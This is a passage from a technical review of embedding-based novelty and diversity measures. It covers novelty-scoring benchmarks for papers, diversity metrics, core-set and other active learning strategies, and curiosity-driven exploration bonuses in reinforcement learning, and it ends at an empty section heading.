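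RAG-Novelty's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the technical ratings, while the other seven systems had correlations between −0.12 and 0.18. RAG-Novelty gives a language model the paper's title and abstract, along with the average date and similarity of related papers. When Liu and Zhai swapped in the averages for a different paper, the correlation was still 0.68. RAG-Novelty also lowered its score for only 28% of papers after an exact copy entered the literature. A system's scores can therefore correlate with reviewers' novelty ratings even if it almost ignores earlier work, perhaps because it recognises abstracts that reviewers tend to like.

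Liu and Zhai also report that RAG-Novelty's correlation disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the low-rated group, which left little variation for any score to predict. Reviewers may also favour a paper partly because it is new. The ratings therefore probably contain some information about novelty, but it is hard to separate from overall quality in these samples. The same caution applies to Schopf and Färber's benchmark of research ideas, which takes its labels from the same two years of reviews.

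### Variety, balance and disparity

Su and colleagues built EmbDivBench (October 2026), a similar test for diversity scores. It covers 21 measures, which they sort into four families by how the formula works. The last column shows each measure's average result on real text, on a scale explained below.

| Family | What the formulas use | Best measure on real text | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
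| Distance-based | distances between pairs of items | Chamfer distance, the average distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Geometry-based | the space the items occupy | Cluster inertia, the spread of items around their cluster centres | 0.85 |
| Distribution-based | how items are distributed, often through entropy | Vendi Score | 0.77 |
| Graph-based | a network of links between items | Graph Entropy | 0.88 |

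The benchmark separates three components of diversity in a collection of sentences. Variety is the number of topics, balance is how evenly the sentences are divided among them, and disparity is how different the topics are from one another. Su and colleagues built a series of five sets for each component, with 10,000 items in each set. The variety series rises from 10 to 50 topics. The balance series runs from a set in which one topic has half the items to a set in which all topics have equal shares. In the disparity series, every set has 50 topics, drawn from between 10 and 50 broader domains.

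Each measure uses only the vectors. Its result is the rank correlation between its scores and the intended order of the five sets, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

Graph Entropy did best overall. For each item, it divides the distance to every other item by the total of those distances and calculates the entropy of the resulting shares. It then adds up the entropies of all items. In a set with few topics, each item is close to many others and far from the rest, so the shares are uneven and the entropy is low. More topics make the shares more even and the entropy higher.

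### From simulated vectors to real text

Su and colleagues ran the tests first on simulated vectors and then on sentences from Wikipedia. The simulated vectors cluster around randomly chosen centres that represent topics, with related topics close together. They involve no encoder, so they test only the formula. Six measures, including mean pairwise distance, the Vendi Score and Graph Entropy, had average correlations of at least 0.9 on all three components, with little variation between repeats.

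Every measure did worse on the Wikipedia sentences than on the simulated data. The average correlation for mean pairwise distance fell by about half. For Log-Determinant, which measures the volume the vectors span, the correlation with disparity fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance because several alternatives beat it on all three components.

The score's ceiling may be part of the problem. In the example with equal groups, going from 40 groups to 50 raises the score only from 0.975 to 0.98. If the ten extra groups also reduced the average distance between groups by 1%, the score would fall to about 0.97 even though variety had increased.

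The drop on real text may have causes other than the encoder. Real embeddings lie in narrow cones and contain hubs, unlike the simulated vectors, so a formula can fail on them even when the encoder has captured the meaning well. The labels also contain errors. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% had no clear connection to their topic. For instance, a sentence about where an inventor of metal detectors had studied came under "Prisons". The error rate didn't vary significantly within any series, so Su and colleagues don't expect the errors to change the order of the sets.

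Changing only the encoder, and not the sentences or the formula, shows the effect of the embedding more directly. Mean pairwise distance did poorly on both variety and balance with MiniLM and reasonably well on both with Qwen3. With a third encoder, E5, it did well on balance but poorly on variety. Graph Entropy's result for disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. Most measures improved with Qwen3, but Su and colleagues had also used it to choose topics that lay far apart, which may have given it an advantage.

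A smaller experiment in *emb-diversity* shows that the choice of content can complicate such tests. It started with 1,000 lines of news and added scientific abstracts, text from GitHub and text from YouTube one source at a time, while keeping the total at 1,000. The Vendi Score rose at every step, from 90 to 138, 179 and 203, while Graph Entropy dipped slightly at the first step. But YouTube text alone had a Vendi Score of 193, higher than the 179 for the other three sources combined, so the last increase may come more from the variety within the YouTube text than from the number of sources.

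### Passing the tests without matching people

Liu and Zhai call their axioms necessary but not sufficient, because a system could pass every test and still judge novelty poorly. One reason is that a score passes if it moves in the right direction, however slightly. Suppose a paper's mean distance to 1,500 earlier papers is 0.5. Adding an exact copy of the paper to that set lowers the mean to about 0.4997. The score passes, but the change is too small for any practical cut-off to detect the copy.

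Ba and colleagues observed a similar issue with 90 problems that each had two different solutions. They gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other, until both used the same method. The Vendi Score fell for 88 of the 90 problems, but the overall decline was only 4.2%.

A benchmark also tests only the changes its designers thought of. Graph Entropy, the best measure on EmbDivBench, depends on the proportions between distances, so dividing every distance by 100 doesn't change the score. Four items score about 4.39 whether every pair is 1 apart or 0.01 apart. Graph Entropy could therefore give four near-copies the same score as four unrelated texts.

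Researchers can disagree about which direction is right. Suppose one set has nine copies of story A and one of story B, while another has five of each. Under Su and colleagues' balance test, the second set should score higher. But Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that any measure meeting their requirements for duplicates and smooth change must give both sets the same score, because both sets contain the same two distinct stories. No measure can therefore satisfy both standards when sets contain exact copies.

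Ba and colleagues' measure joins all the items with the shortest possible network of links and adds up a quarter of each link's squared length. An extra copy adds a link of length 0, so it doesn't change the score. The measure agreed well with the human ratings in Tevet and Berant's data for replies and three-word prompts, but less well for stories. In the story data, 58% of the sets contained exact repeats, and the ratings closely followed the number of different responses. Agreement improved after Ba and colleagues removed the repeats. The people rating the stories seem to have cared about exact repeats, which by design don't affect the measure.

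## Which examples a distance picks for labelling in active learning

Labels are often the most expensive part of training a model. A hospital may hold a million scans but can afford to have radiologists label only a few thousand. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. Developers first train a model on a small labelled set. The algorithm uses that model to pick a batch of unlabelled examples, people label them, and the developers retrain the model on the larger set. They repeat this until the budget runs out.

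Some active learning strategies pick the examples that the current model is least sure about. Others use distance as a novelty score and pick examples whose embeddings lie far from those of the labelled set, which serves as the reference set. The usual baseline is random selection. If a strategy produces a worse model than random selection does, it has wasted some of the labelling budget, and researchers can measure this without asking anyone to rate novelty.

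### Core-set selection, step by step

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known distance-based strategy, core-set selection. They wanted to avoid a weakness of uncertainty-based strategies, which can fill a batch with similar examples. The greedy version has three steps:

1. For every unlabelled example, find the distance to the nearest labelled example.
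2. Pick the example for which this distance is largest.
3. Treat that example as labelled, update the distances, and repeat until the batch is full.

The aim is to reduce the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest labelled example.

Suppose a developer is training a model to name birds, and the embeddings lie on a line. The only labelled photograph is of a robin, and its embedding is at 0. The unlabelled pool contains two more robins at 1 and 2, three gulls at 8, 9 and 10, and a black picture at −15, taken with the lens cap on.

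| Pick | Photograph | Distance to nearest labelled photograph | Covering radius afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lens cap, at −15 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | gull, at 10 | 10 | 2 |

A developer who can label only one picture ends up labelling the all-black one and still has no labelled picture of a gull. A person would agree that the black picture is unlike the others, but labelling it doesn't help the model name birds.

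Greedy k-medoids, a related method, picks the example that most reduces the average distance to the nearest labelled example. Labelling the black picture would reduce this average for the six unlabelled photographs from 7.5 to 5. Labelling the middle gull would reduce it to about 3.3, so k-medoids picks the gull first.

Sener and Savarese knew that outliers were a weakness. Their full method may leave up to 0.01% of the pool uncovered, or five images in 50,000. The method beat random selection and several uncertainty-based strategies on three image datasets. K-medoids did poorly, which they attributed to its neglect of unusual images. *Active Learning with Low-Rank Structure for Data Selection* (2026) still describes core-set selection as a major step forward.

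Sener and Savarese also justified the method theoretically. They proved that, under certain assumptions, there is a limit on how much a model's average loss on the whole pool can differ from its average loss on the labelled examples, and that this limit shrinks as the covering radius shrinks. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, shows that the limit is usually too loose to be useful. When every image has one definite label, a useful limit requires at least that the radius be smaller than the smallest distance between two images with different labels. In a pool of 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, greedy core-set selection would have to label 88% to 93% of the images to reach a radius that small, depending on the distance measure.

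Equilbey also compared the strategies in practice, starting with 20 labelled images and adding up to 128. On MNIST, core-set selection was less accurate than random selection with all four distances that did not depend on labels. It picked isolated images and left most of the pool further from a labelled example than random selection did. But it beat random selection when the distances came from a network retrained after each batch. On both image pools, k-medoids beat random selection with every distance tested. Sener and Savarese's results may differ partly because they labelled thousands of images, so a few isolated ones took up a much smaller share of their labels.

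### Groups of examples that a model cannot learn

One lens-cap picture does limited harm, because once it has a label, similar pictures have a close labelled neighbour. Large groups of examples that the model cannot learn are a bigger problem. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found such groups in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They tested eight strategies, including versions of core-set selection, with five models and four datasets. The strategies did little or no better than random selection, and some did worse.

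To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples, this probability stayed low throughout. The researchers call these examples collective outliers because they form groups that differ from the rest of the data. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?", and others required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Others were too vague, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

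Uncertainty-based strategies choose these examples because the model is unsure of their answers. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that core-set selection chooses them because they look different from the labelled examples. The model then fails to learn a useful representation of them, so similar questions still look different in the next round.

The researchers then removed the examples that were hardest to learn and ran the strategies again. With half the pool removed, active learning needed as few as a third to a half of the labels that random selection needed to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25% of the pool, and smaller still at 10%. This supports their diagnosis, but it isn't a practical remedy, because they needed labels for the whole pool to decide what to remove. Half the pool is also more than the 25% to 30% they had identified as collective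 outliers, so they must have removed other examples too.

Whether an example is learnable depends on the model. The models in this 2021 study struggled with questions about written text, but many current multimodal models can read it and might benefit from those labels. These questions may also matter a great deal to users. A blind person using an app that describes pictures may well need to know what a sign says, so a developer who removes such questions to improve average accuracy may make the app less useful.

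### When unusual examples are worth labelling

Examples far from the others can also be among the most useful to label. *In Defense of Core-set* (Kim and Shin, 2022) trained a network on 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how crowded the embedding space was around each unlabelled image. Density had a correlation of −0.71 with the network's uncertainty, so the network tended to be less sure about images in sparse regions, probably because the boundaries between classes often run through them. Density had a correlation of only −0.27 with the network's loss, so it was a much weaker guide to how wrong the network was.

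Kim and Shin then changed core-set selection to favour sparse regions. Their method sorts the pool into groups by density, gives the sparser groups a larger share of the budget, and runs greedy selection within each group. The table shows the percentage of test images that the resulting networks classified correctly.

| Share of images labelled | Random | Core-set | Density-aware core-set |
|---|---|---|---|
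| 4% | 59.9 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 79.5 | 82.2 | 84.3 |
| 20% | 87.0 | 89.8 | 90.4 |

Labelling every image gave 92.1%, so the methods had little room to differ by the end. These results are compatible with those of Karamcheti and colleagues because the datasets differ. Every CIFAR-10 image belongs to one of ten classes, so even an odd-looking one usually has a label that the network can learn. Questions that people wrote about pictures include many more that a model can't answer. A distant example can therefore be a useful boundary case or an unlearnable one, and its distance alone doesn't show which.

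Avoiding outliers has its own cost, as Giouroukis, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2025), in *DUAL*, found when they tested active learning for text summarisation. They used three models and four kinds of document: emails, personal stories from Reddit, how-to articles and US congressional bills. An existing embedding-based method called IDDS scores each document as

score = λ × (mean similarity to unlabelled documents) − (1 − λ) × (mean similarity to labelled documents)

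where λ sets the balance between the two. IDDS therefore looks for documents that are typical of the pool but unlike those already labelled. An uncertainty-based method called BAS generates several summaries of a document and measures how much they differ.

The researchers measured how diverse the chosen documents were by their average distance from their centre, and how outlying they were by their average distance to their ten nearest neighbours in the pool. Random selection and BAS chose the most diverse documents but also more outliers. IDDS chose the fewest outliers but tended to stay in one region and sometimes missed a whole cluster of documents. With one model on the how-to articles, IDDS led at first, but its results began to decline after about 40 to 50 labels and eventually fell below those of random selection.

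Giouroukis and colleagues combined the approaches in a method called DUAL. It uses IDDS to find a small group of typical documents, then picks for labelling the one on which the model's summaries differ most, unless they differ so much that the document is probably noise. It excludes the rest of the group from later rounds and adds some random documents. DUAL matched or beat random selection in every combination of model and dataset. The researchers inferred that outliers were harmful, but they did not test this by removing the outliers and retraining the models. Some of the unusual emails may have been worth summarising.

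### Searching for a rare category

Finding rare examples by random labelling takes many labels. If 1% of documents belong to a category, labelling 1,000 documents at random will find only about ten that belong to it. Developers therefore often start with a keyword search, which may find only one part of the category. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether active learning then finds the rest.

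Their harder task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 424 of 31,587 social media comments. The starting set had 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. Each strategy then chose 1,000 more comments to label, in ten batches, and the researchers retrained a small language model after each batch. Recall is the share of hateful test comments that the final model found, and F1 combines recall with precision. All figures are averages over 25 runs.

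| Strategy | Recall for religions missing from the starting set | Recall for Muslims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least confidence (the model is least sure) | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| BADGE (combines uncertainty and variety) | 10% | 22% | 0.12 |
| Core-set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Core-set selection was no better than random selection at finding hate speech against the missing religions. Least-confidence selection did much worse, probably because the first model classified such comments as harmless with high confidence, so the method rarely selected them.

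Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones, using the language model's embeddings. It then selects the comments that this classifier is most confident are unlabelled. Like core-set selection, it looks for comments unlike the labelled set and ignores the language model's predictions. Of the comments it selected, 101 were hateful, and 94 of those were about the missing religions.

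Silcock and Löwe say that their experiments do not explain why the two methods performed so differently. The second classifier can learn which directions in the space matter, whereas core-set selection uses a fixed distance, which can give too much weight to irrelevant variation. But the researchers also took the embeddings from the language model differently, averaging over all the words for core-set selection and using the representation of a single token for the discriminative method. The difference in results could therefore come from the embeddings, the selection rule or both.

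Core-set selection worked well on an easier task with news articles. The category combined world news and sport, but the starting examples contained only world news. The model found 90% of the sports articles after core-set selection, 56% after random selection, and between 86% and 91% after each of the other active strategies. Sports articles seem easy to recognise once the model has a few labelled examples.

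An overall score may not show what a strategy misses. In the hate speech task, the highest F1 of any strategy was 0.18, and neither discriminative active learning nor random selection scored significantly lower. But discriminative active learning had more than three times the recall of random selection for the missing religions. Precision was below 0.2 for every strategy, so more than four out of five flagged comments were false alarms.

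### New to the learner or new to a person

A disagreement between a novelty score and human judgement, which earlier sections treated as an error, may be harmless or even useful in active learning, where the aim is to improve a model. Suppose the bird model recognises gulls only from the side. A person may see nothing new in a front view of the same gull, but labelling it could correct that weakness. Conversely, the first parrot in the collection is new to a person, but its label adds little if the model already recognises parrots from earlier training.

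A mismatch between a distance and people's judgement of what is new therefore matters when it wastes labels on examples that don't help the model, or when it causes the model to miss rare cases that people care about. A comparison with random labelling can reveal the waste, but overall accuracy may hardly change if the model misses hate speech against a small religious group. To detect that failure, developers need test examples of such speech, and they may not know that they need them.

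Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, tried to measure the diversity of training examples by their effect on a model. For each example, they calculated a gradient, which shows how training on it would change the model's parameters. Examples whose gradients point the same way would change the model in much the same way, even if their topics differ. Their score, G-Vendi, is the Vendi Score calculated from gradients instead of embeddings.

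They trained more than 300 models on synthetic datasets and tested them on benchmarks unlike the training data. The table shows the rank correlation between each of three scores and the models' performance, among datasets of the same size.

| Diversity score | Mathematics | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Vendi Score with embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
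| Mean pairwise distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Embeddings did fairly well here, but they can fail, as a controlled comparison shows. Jung and colleagues generated two collections of mathematics problems from example problems and descriptions of imaginary people. The first used 10,000 examples and 100 people, which gave it many kinds of reasoning. The second used 100 examples and 10,000 people, which gave it many topics and phrasings. Models trained on 10,000 problems from the first collection did much better on the unseen benchmarks than models trained on 10,000 from the second (54.8 against 38.2). The first collection also scored higher for diversity on G-Vendi (63.2 against 51.9), but lower on the Vendi Score with embeddings (22.0 against 24.5).

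Embeddings could be a reasonable measure of diversity for someone who wanted problems about many different situations, but the models benefited more from varied reasoning. The gradients came from a small separate model, so G-Vendi doesn't measure exactly what is new to the model being trained. *Spokes* (2026) also favours gradients for choosing training data, because embedding-based diversity scores soon level off on very large text collections and no longer distinguish between subsets.

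### An embedding score that predicts training benefit

A better formula can make embedding distances more useful for choosing training data. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied instruction tuning, which trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, trained LLaMA-3-8B on each one, and had GPT-4 judge the resulting models' answers. They compared the models' performance with the datasets' scores on 11 existing diversity measures and a new one, NovelSum.

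NovelSum adds up a novelty score for each example x in a dataset:

novelty(x) = Σ (1/rank of y) × √(density around y) × d(x, y), summed over all other examples y

The nearest example has rank 1 and the next has rank 2, so close neighbours count most. Density is high where an example's ten nearest neighbours in the full pool are close to it. Including density partly corrects for missed novelty by making distances count for more in crowded regions, such as mathematics and code, where examples with similar embeddings may still contain different information.

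NovelSum's correlation with performance was 0.97, compared with 0.78 for the Vendi Score and 0.76 for the sum of cosine distances. For datasets of equal size, that sum gives the same ranking as mean pairwise distance. Without the weighting by rank, NovelSum's correlation fell to 0.55. With another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and 25 datasets, the correlations were 0.90 for NovelSum, 0.60 for the Vendi Score and 0.51 for the sum of cosine distances.

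These correlations may overstate how well NovelSum would choose between good datasets. Some of the datasets contained only 100 distinct examples, repeated many times, and produced much worse models than the others. Others came from different sources, which may have differed in quality as well as diversity. But NovelSum also worked as a selection rule. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly added the example with the highest novelty, the resulting LLaMA models scored 1.55 on the study's combined performance scale, compared with 1.20 for random selection and 1.31 for greedy core-set selection.

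Core-set selection also beat random selection with Qwen, at 1.45 against 0.87. Yang and colleagues had already removed examples shorter than 256 tokens (words or parts of words), because many were of poor quality and lay far from everything else. This left fewer bad outliers for the greedy rule to pick. But filtering by length can also remove good examples, including short requests of a kind the model has never seen.

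## What a curious agent treats as new

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a game or controls a robot, by giving it a reward when it does well. In some tasks rewards are so rare that an agent trying random actions may never earn one. Designers therefore often add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching something new:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

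where β sets the weight of the bonus.

In a small world, the bonus can depend on simple counts. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state, falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting fails for an agent that sees through a camera, because it almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Jaegle and colleagues say that such an agent needs to recognise one place from different viewpoints and to use what different places have in common, such as the fact that ripe fruit is rarely green. Most methods get both abilities from a learned embedding, so an error in the embedding makes the agent seek the wrong things.

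### A bonus for failed predictions

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for reaching views it could not predict. Let φ(s) be the embedding of the current view s. A network takes φ(s) and the agent's action, and predicts the embedding of the next view, s′. The bonus is

bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

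where η is a constant. This is a squared Euclidean distance, but it runs from the predicted view to the actual one, not from a new view to remembered ones. In Barto and colleagues' terms, it measures surprise. The network gradually learns to predict familiar places, so the bonus there shrinks and the agent has a reason to move on.

The encoder that produces φ trains on a separate task, which is to predict the action the agent took between two successive views. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with this prediction, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them.

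Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it learned to reach the vest in every run with the bonus and in none without it. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus succeeded in 66% of runs, probably two out of three. A version that predicted pixels instead of embeddings never succeeded from that distance. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except the bonus got through more than 30% of the first level but could not pass a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

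### The noisy television

A television in the maze might show one of two pictures at random, with embeddings at 0 and 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. A new corridor might begin with an error of 4, but that error falls towards 0 as the agent learns to predict the corridor. Once it drops below 0.25, the television gives the agent a larger reward than the corridor does. The television keeps rewarding the agent for novelty, even though a person would soon regard the pictures as more of the same.

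An encoder trained to identify the agent's actions solves the problem if the agent can't influence the noise. Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the agent's view with random noise. Their agent still achieved a perfect score when it started 270 steps from the goal, while the version that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

The solution fails when the agent's own actions can cause the random changes. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically even with the action-based encoder, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. The likely reason is that a change of channel shows that the agent probably took that action, so the encoder has to represent what is on the screen, and the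 next picture is still unpredictable.

An agent can fall into the same trap without a television. In Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, an agent that received a bonus for failed predictions played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near the doorway could not predict which room it would be in next.

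According to the television study, an encoder trained to identify actions may also leave out important parts of the environment that the agent can't immediately affect. For example, a warning light may show that a bridge ahead is about to close. The light doesn't help identify which way the agent has just moved, so views with the light on and off may get nearly the same embedding. The agent would then miss a change that anyone who needs to cross the bridge would consider new.

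The choice of encoder made little difference in many games. The television study also trained agents on 48 Atari games with no reward except the bonus. Agents scored higher than one acting at random in 75% of the games with the learned, action-based encoder, and in 70% with an encoder whose random weights never changed. The learned encoder had an advantage when the scenery changed. Training on a daytime level of Super Mario Bros. helped agents on another daytime level with either encoder, but it helped on a level with night colours only with the learned one.

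Good scores in games are also limited evidence that a bonus matches what people consider new. Game designers, unlike the people who lay out warehouses or city streets, tend to put new sights where they want players to go, so an agent that seeks novelty in a game often makes progress too.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation removes the randomness from what the agent has to predict. A target network f, with random weights that never change, turns each view x into a vector. A second network, f̂, learns to produce the same vectors for the views the agent has seen. The bonus is the remaining error:

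bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error tends to be small for views like those already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. Each view always has the same target, so if a television shows ten fixed pictures, f̂ can learn all ten targets and the bonus fades, even if the pictures appear in random order.

Burda and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. The table shows average final scores.

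| Game | No bonus | Bonus for failing to predict the next view | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The method helped greatly in three of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

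The agent also treated some familiar situations as new. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. Barto and colleagues insist on distinguishing what is rare from what is new, and by that distinction these moments are only rare.

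The bonus also gave the agent too little incentive to try new plans. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to find. The bonus scores one view at a time, and the agent rarely came across this strategy.

### Distance to remembered views

Other agents store embeddings of past views and measure how far each new view lies from them. *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau, 2020) uses the average distance from a state to its k nearest neighbours in memory as the bonus. Its encoder learns to predict the result of each action, which places states with similar consequences close together. In a maze with a key, the states where the agent held the key formed a separate group from those where it did not.

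Without such training, a distance can easily rank the key too low. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, give an example from a grid world in which 10 marks the agent's cell and 5 marks the key's. If empty cells are 0, moving one cell changes two entries by 10, a Euclidean distance of about 14.1. Picking up the key changes one entry by 5. An agent rewarded for large changes therefore learns to walk around rather than take the key. Parisi and colleagues instead reward changes that have rarely happened before, so picking up the key earns the most.

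Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, turn distances into an approximate count of earlier visits:

bonus = 1 / (√(Σ K) + c)

K = ε / (d²/m + ε)

The sum runs over the nearest remembered views, d is the Euclidean distance to each, and m is a running average of the squared distances to near neighbours. Both c and ε are 0.001. K is 1 for an exact match and about 0.001 for a view at a typical distance. With ten neighbours at a typical distance, the bonus is about 9.9. If one of the ten is an exact match, the bonus drops to about 1. The memory starts empty in each round of play, so familiar places can bring a large bonus again. Random network distillation can multiply the bonus by up to 5 for views that are also new across all of training.

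The researchers trained the encoder on Pathak and colleagues' action task and tested it in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. With five possible colours, even 100 pieces of wall can produce about 10⁷⁰ different pictures. The agent learned to explore systematically, following each branch to its end before turning back. When the encoder kept its random starting weights, the agent did not learn to explore, because moving back and forth between two squares always produced new colours and a new bonus. Random network distillation also failed. Its fixed targets remove the randomness from the prediction task, but they don't help the agent recognise a place whose colours keep changing.

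In Pitfall!, the full agent scored 8,400 on average and visited 46 rooms per round, while earlier methods without human demonstrations or other special help had scored nothing. But adding random network distillation slowed learning in this game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that entering a new room may have earned too little because many rooms look alike (missed novelty), and that a timer on the screen made every moment look slightly different (false novelty). They did not test either explanation separately. They also point out that training on consecutive views can miss delayed effects, such as a switch that opens a gate several seconds later.

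A bonus can hurt performance where rewards are already frequent. In Pong, one version of the agent lost by 9.4 points on average, while a similar agent without the bonus won by 20.9. When the agent learned several strategies at once, including one that ignored the bonus, it won by 19.6.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, measure distance in steps. Their network estimates whether the agent could get from a remembered view to the current one within a few actions, and the agent earns a bonus only if it could not. A new television channel is one button press away, so it earns nothing. In mazes with no task reward, this agent covered at least four times as much ground as one with Pathak and colleagues' bonus. In mazes with a goal, the agent with Pathak and colleagues' bonus had learned to keep firing its weapon because that changed the picture.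 But important things can also be one step away. An agent that opens a drawer and finds a key has moved only a short distance by this measure.

Designers can also build the embedding around a question. In *Being curious about the answers to questions*, Guttenberg, Biehl and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict whether a move would hit a wall, then had an agent choose moves whose embeddings lay furthest from those in its memory. In unfamiliar floor plans, the agent covered as much ground in about 1,900 steps as random movement did in 5,000. The question determines the respect in which two situations count as similar, something Goodman thought every comparison needed.

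### Borrowing human categories from language

People name the differences they care about, so descriptions might help an agent ignore the rest. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2022) measured novelty with encoders trained on images and captions, and found that this improved exploration in simulated 3D worlds. *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Karkus and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP embeddings without further training, and its agents did better than leading methods in environments with rare rewards.

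The benefit of language may have little to do with distances between meanings. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) gave agents short descriptions such as "go to the red door", then replaced each description with an arbitrary number. The numbers don't show that a red door is more like a yellow door than like a key. Agents did nearly as well with them, so in these tasks language helped mainly by grouping many views under one label. The choice of labels therefore determines what the agent treats as new. If there is no separate description for a mouldy apple, an agent that relies on descriptions will treat it as just another apple.

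### Learning a distance from human comparisons

People can compare examples instead of writing descriptions. The method in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) learns a diversity measure from such comparisons and uses it to search for solutions that are good and varied. In a maze test, the learned space was a rotated copy of the maze, and it represented the maze's scale more accurately than a rival method's space did, especially in areas the search had hardly explored.

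Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, developed a similar method at about the same time. A person sees three behaviours, for example three ways in which a robot walks, and says which two are most alike and which two differ most. If behaviours 1 and 2 are the most alike and 1 and 3 the most different, training adjusts the encoder to raise

P = e^(λ s₁₂) / (e^(λ s₁₂) + e^(λ s₁₃))

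where s₁₂ and s₁₃ are cosine similarities and λ is a constant. A search program then divides the learned space into cells and tries to fill each one with the best solution it can find.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, using 25,000 sets of three. The learned space matched the intended differences much better than one learned without feedback, and the final solutions also varied more in those intended ways. They also report better results than with the loss function from *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*.

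In these tests, however, a program answered every question instead of a person. It compared how much of the time each of the robot's feet touched the ground, so its answers never contradicted one another. The tests show that the method can recover a consistent idea of difference from comparisons. Human answers would probably be much noisier. In the THINGS experiments, a person's choice matched the most common choice only about two-thirds of the time. Different people might also be comparing different things.

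### Language models as judges of interest

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that any handmade measure of novelty lets agents score well by producing trivial variations. For example, an agent could rearrange cutlery into slightly new patterns forever. They therefore use a language model to choose among possible tasks, because its training text includes a great deal about what people find interesting or boring.

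Their system first gives each task a weight based on learning progress, meaning how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. A language model then receives a list of the tasks the agent already does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. If a task is predicted to be boring, the system multiplies its weight by 0.001.

One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Choosing tasks at random would spend 1.3% of the practice on interesting tasks. If the agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, choosing by learning progress alone would raise this to 14%. A language model that labelled every task correctly would raise it to 99%. In the experiments, the combined system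 did better than random choice and learning progress alone, in Crafter and in two other environments.

The test favours the language model in one respect. The researchers decided in advance that the game's original tasks were interesting and that numerical repeats were not, a distinction that is easy to recognise in text. Mistakes also have a large effect, because a useful task wrongly labelled boring becomes a thousand times less likely to be chosen. The model's labels can change as the agent masters more tasks, which gives some protection.

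*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) applies the idea to tasks that a language model invents. It finds the most similar tasks in an archive, then asks a language model whether the new one is interesting by comparison. Shahid and colleagues' novelty checker also uses similarity to choose what to compare and a language model to make the judgement. That model could still be too lenient, since the models in Schopf and Färber's benchmark of research ideas rated almost everything as at least somewhat novel.

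### Rewarding language models for new answers

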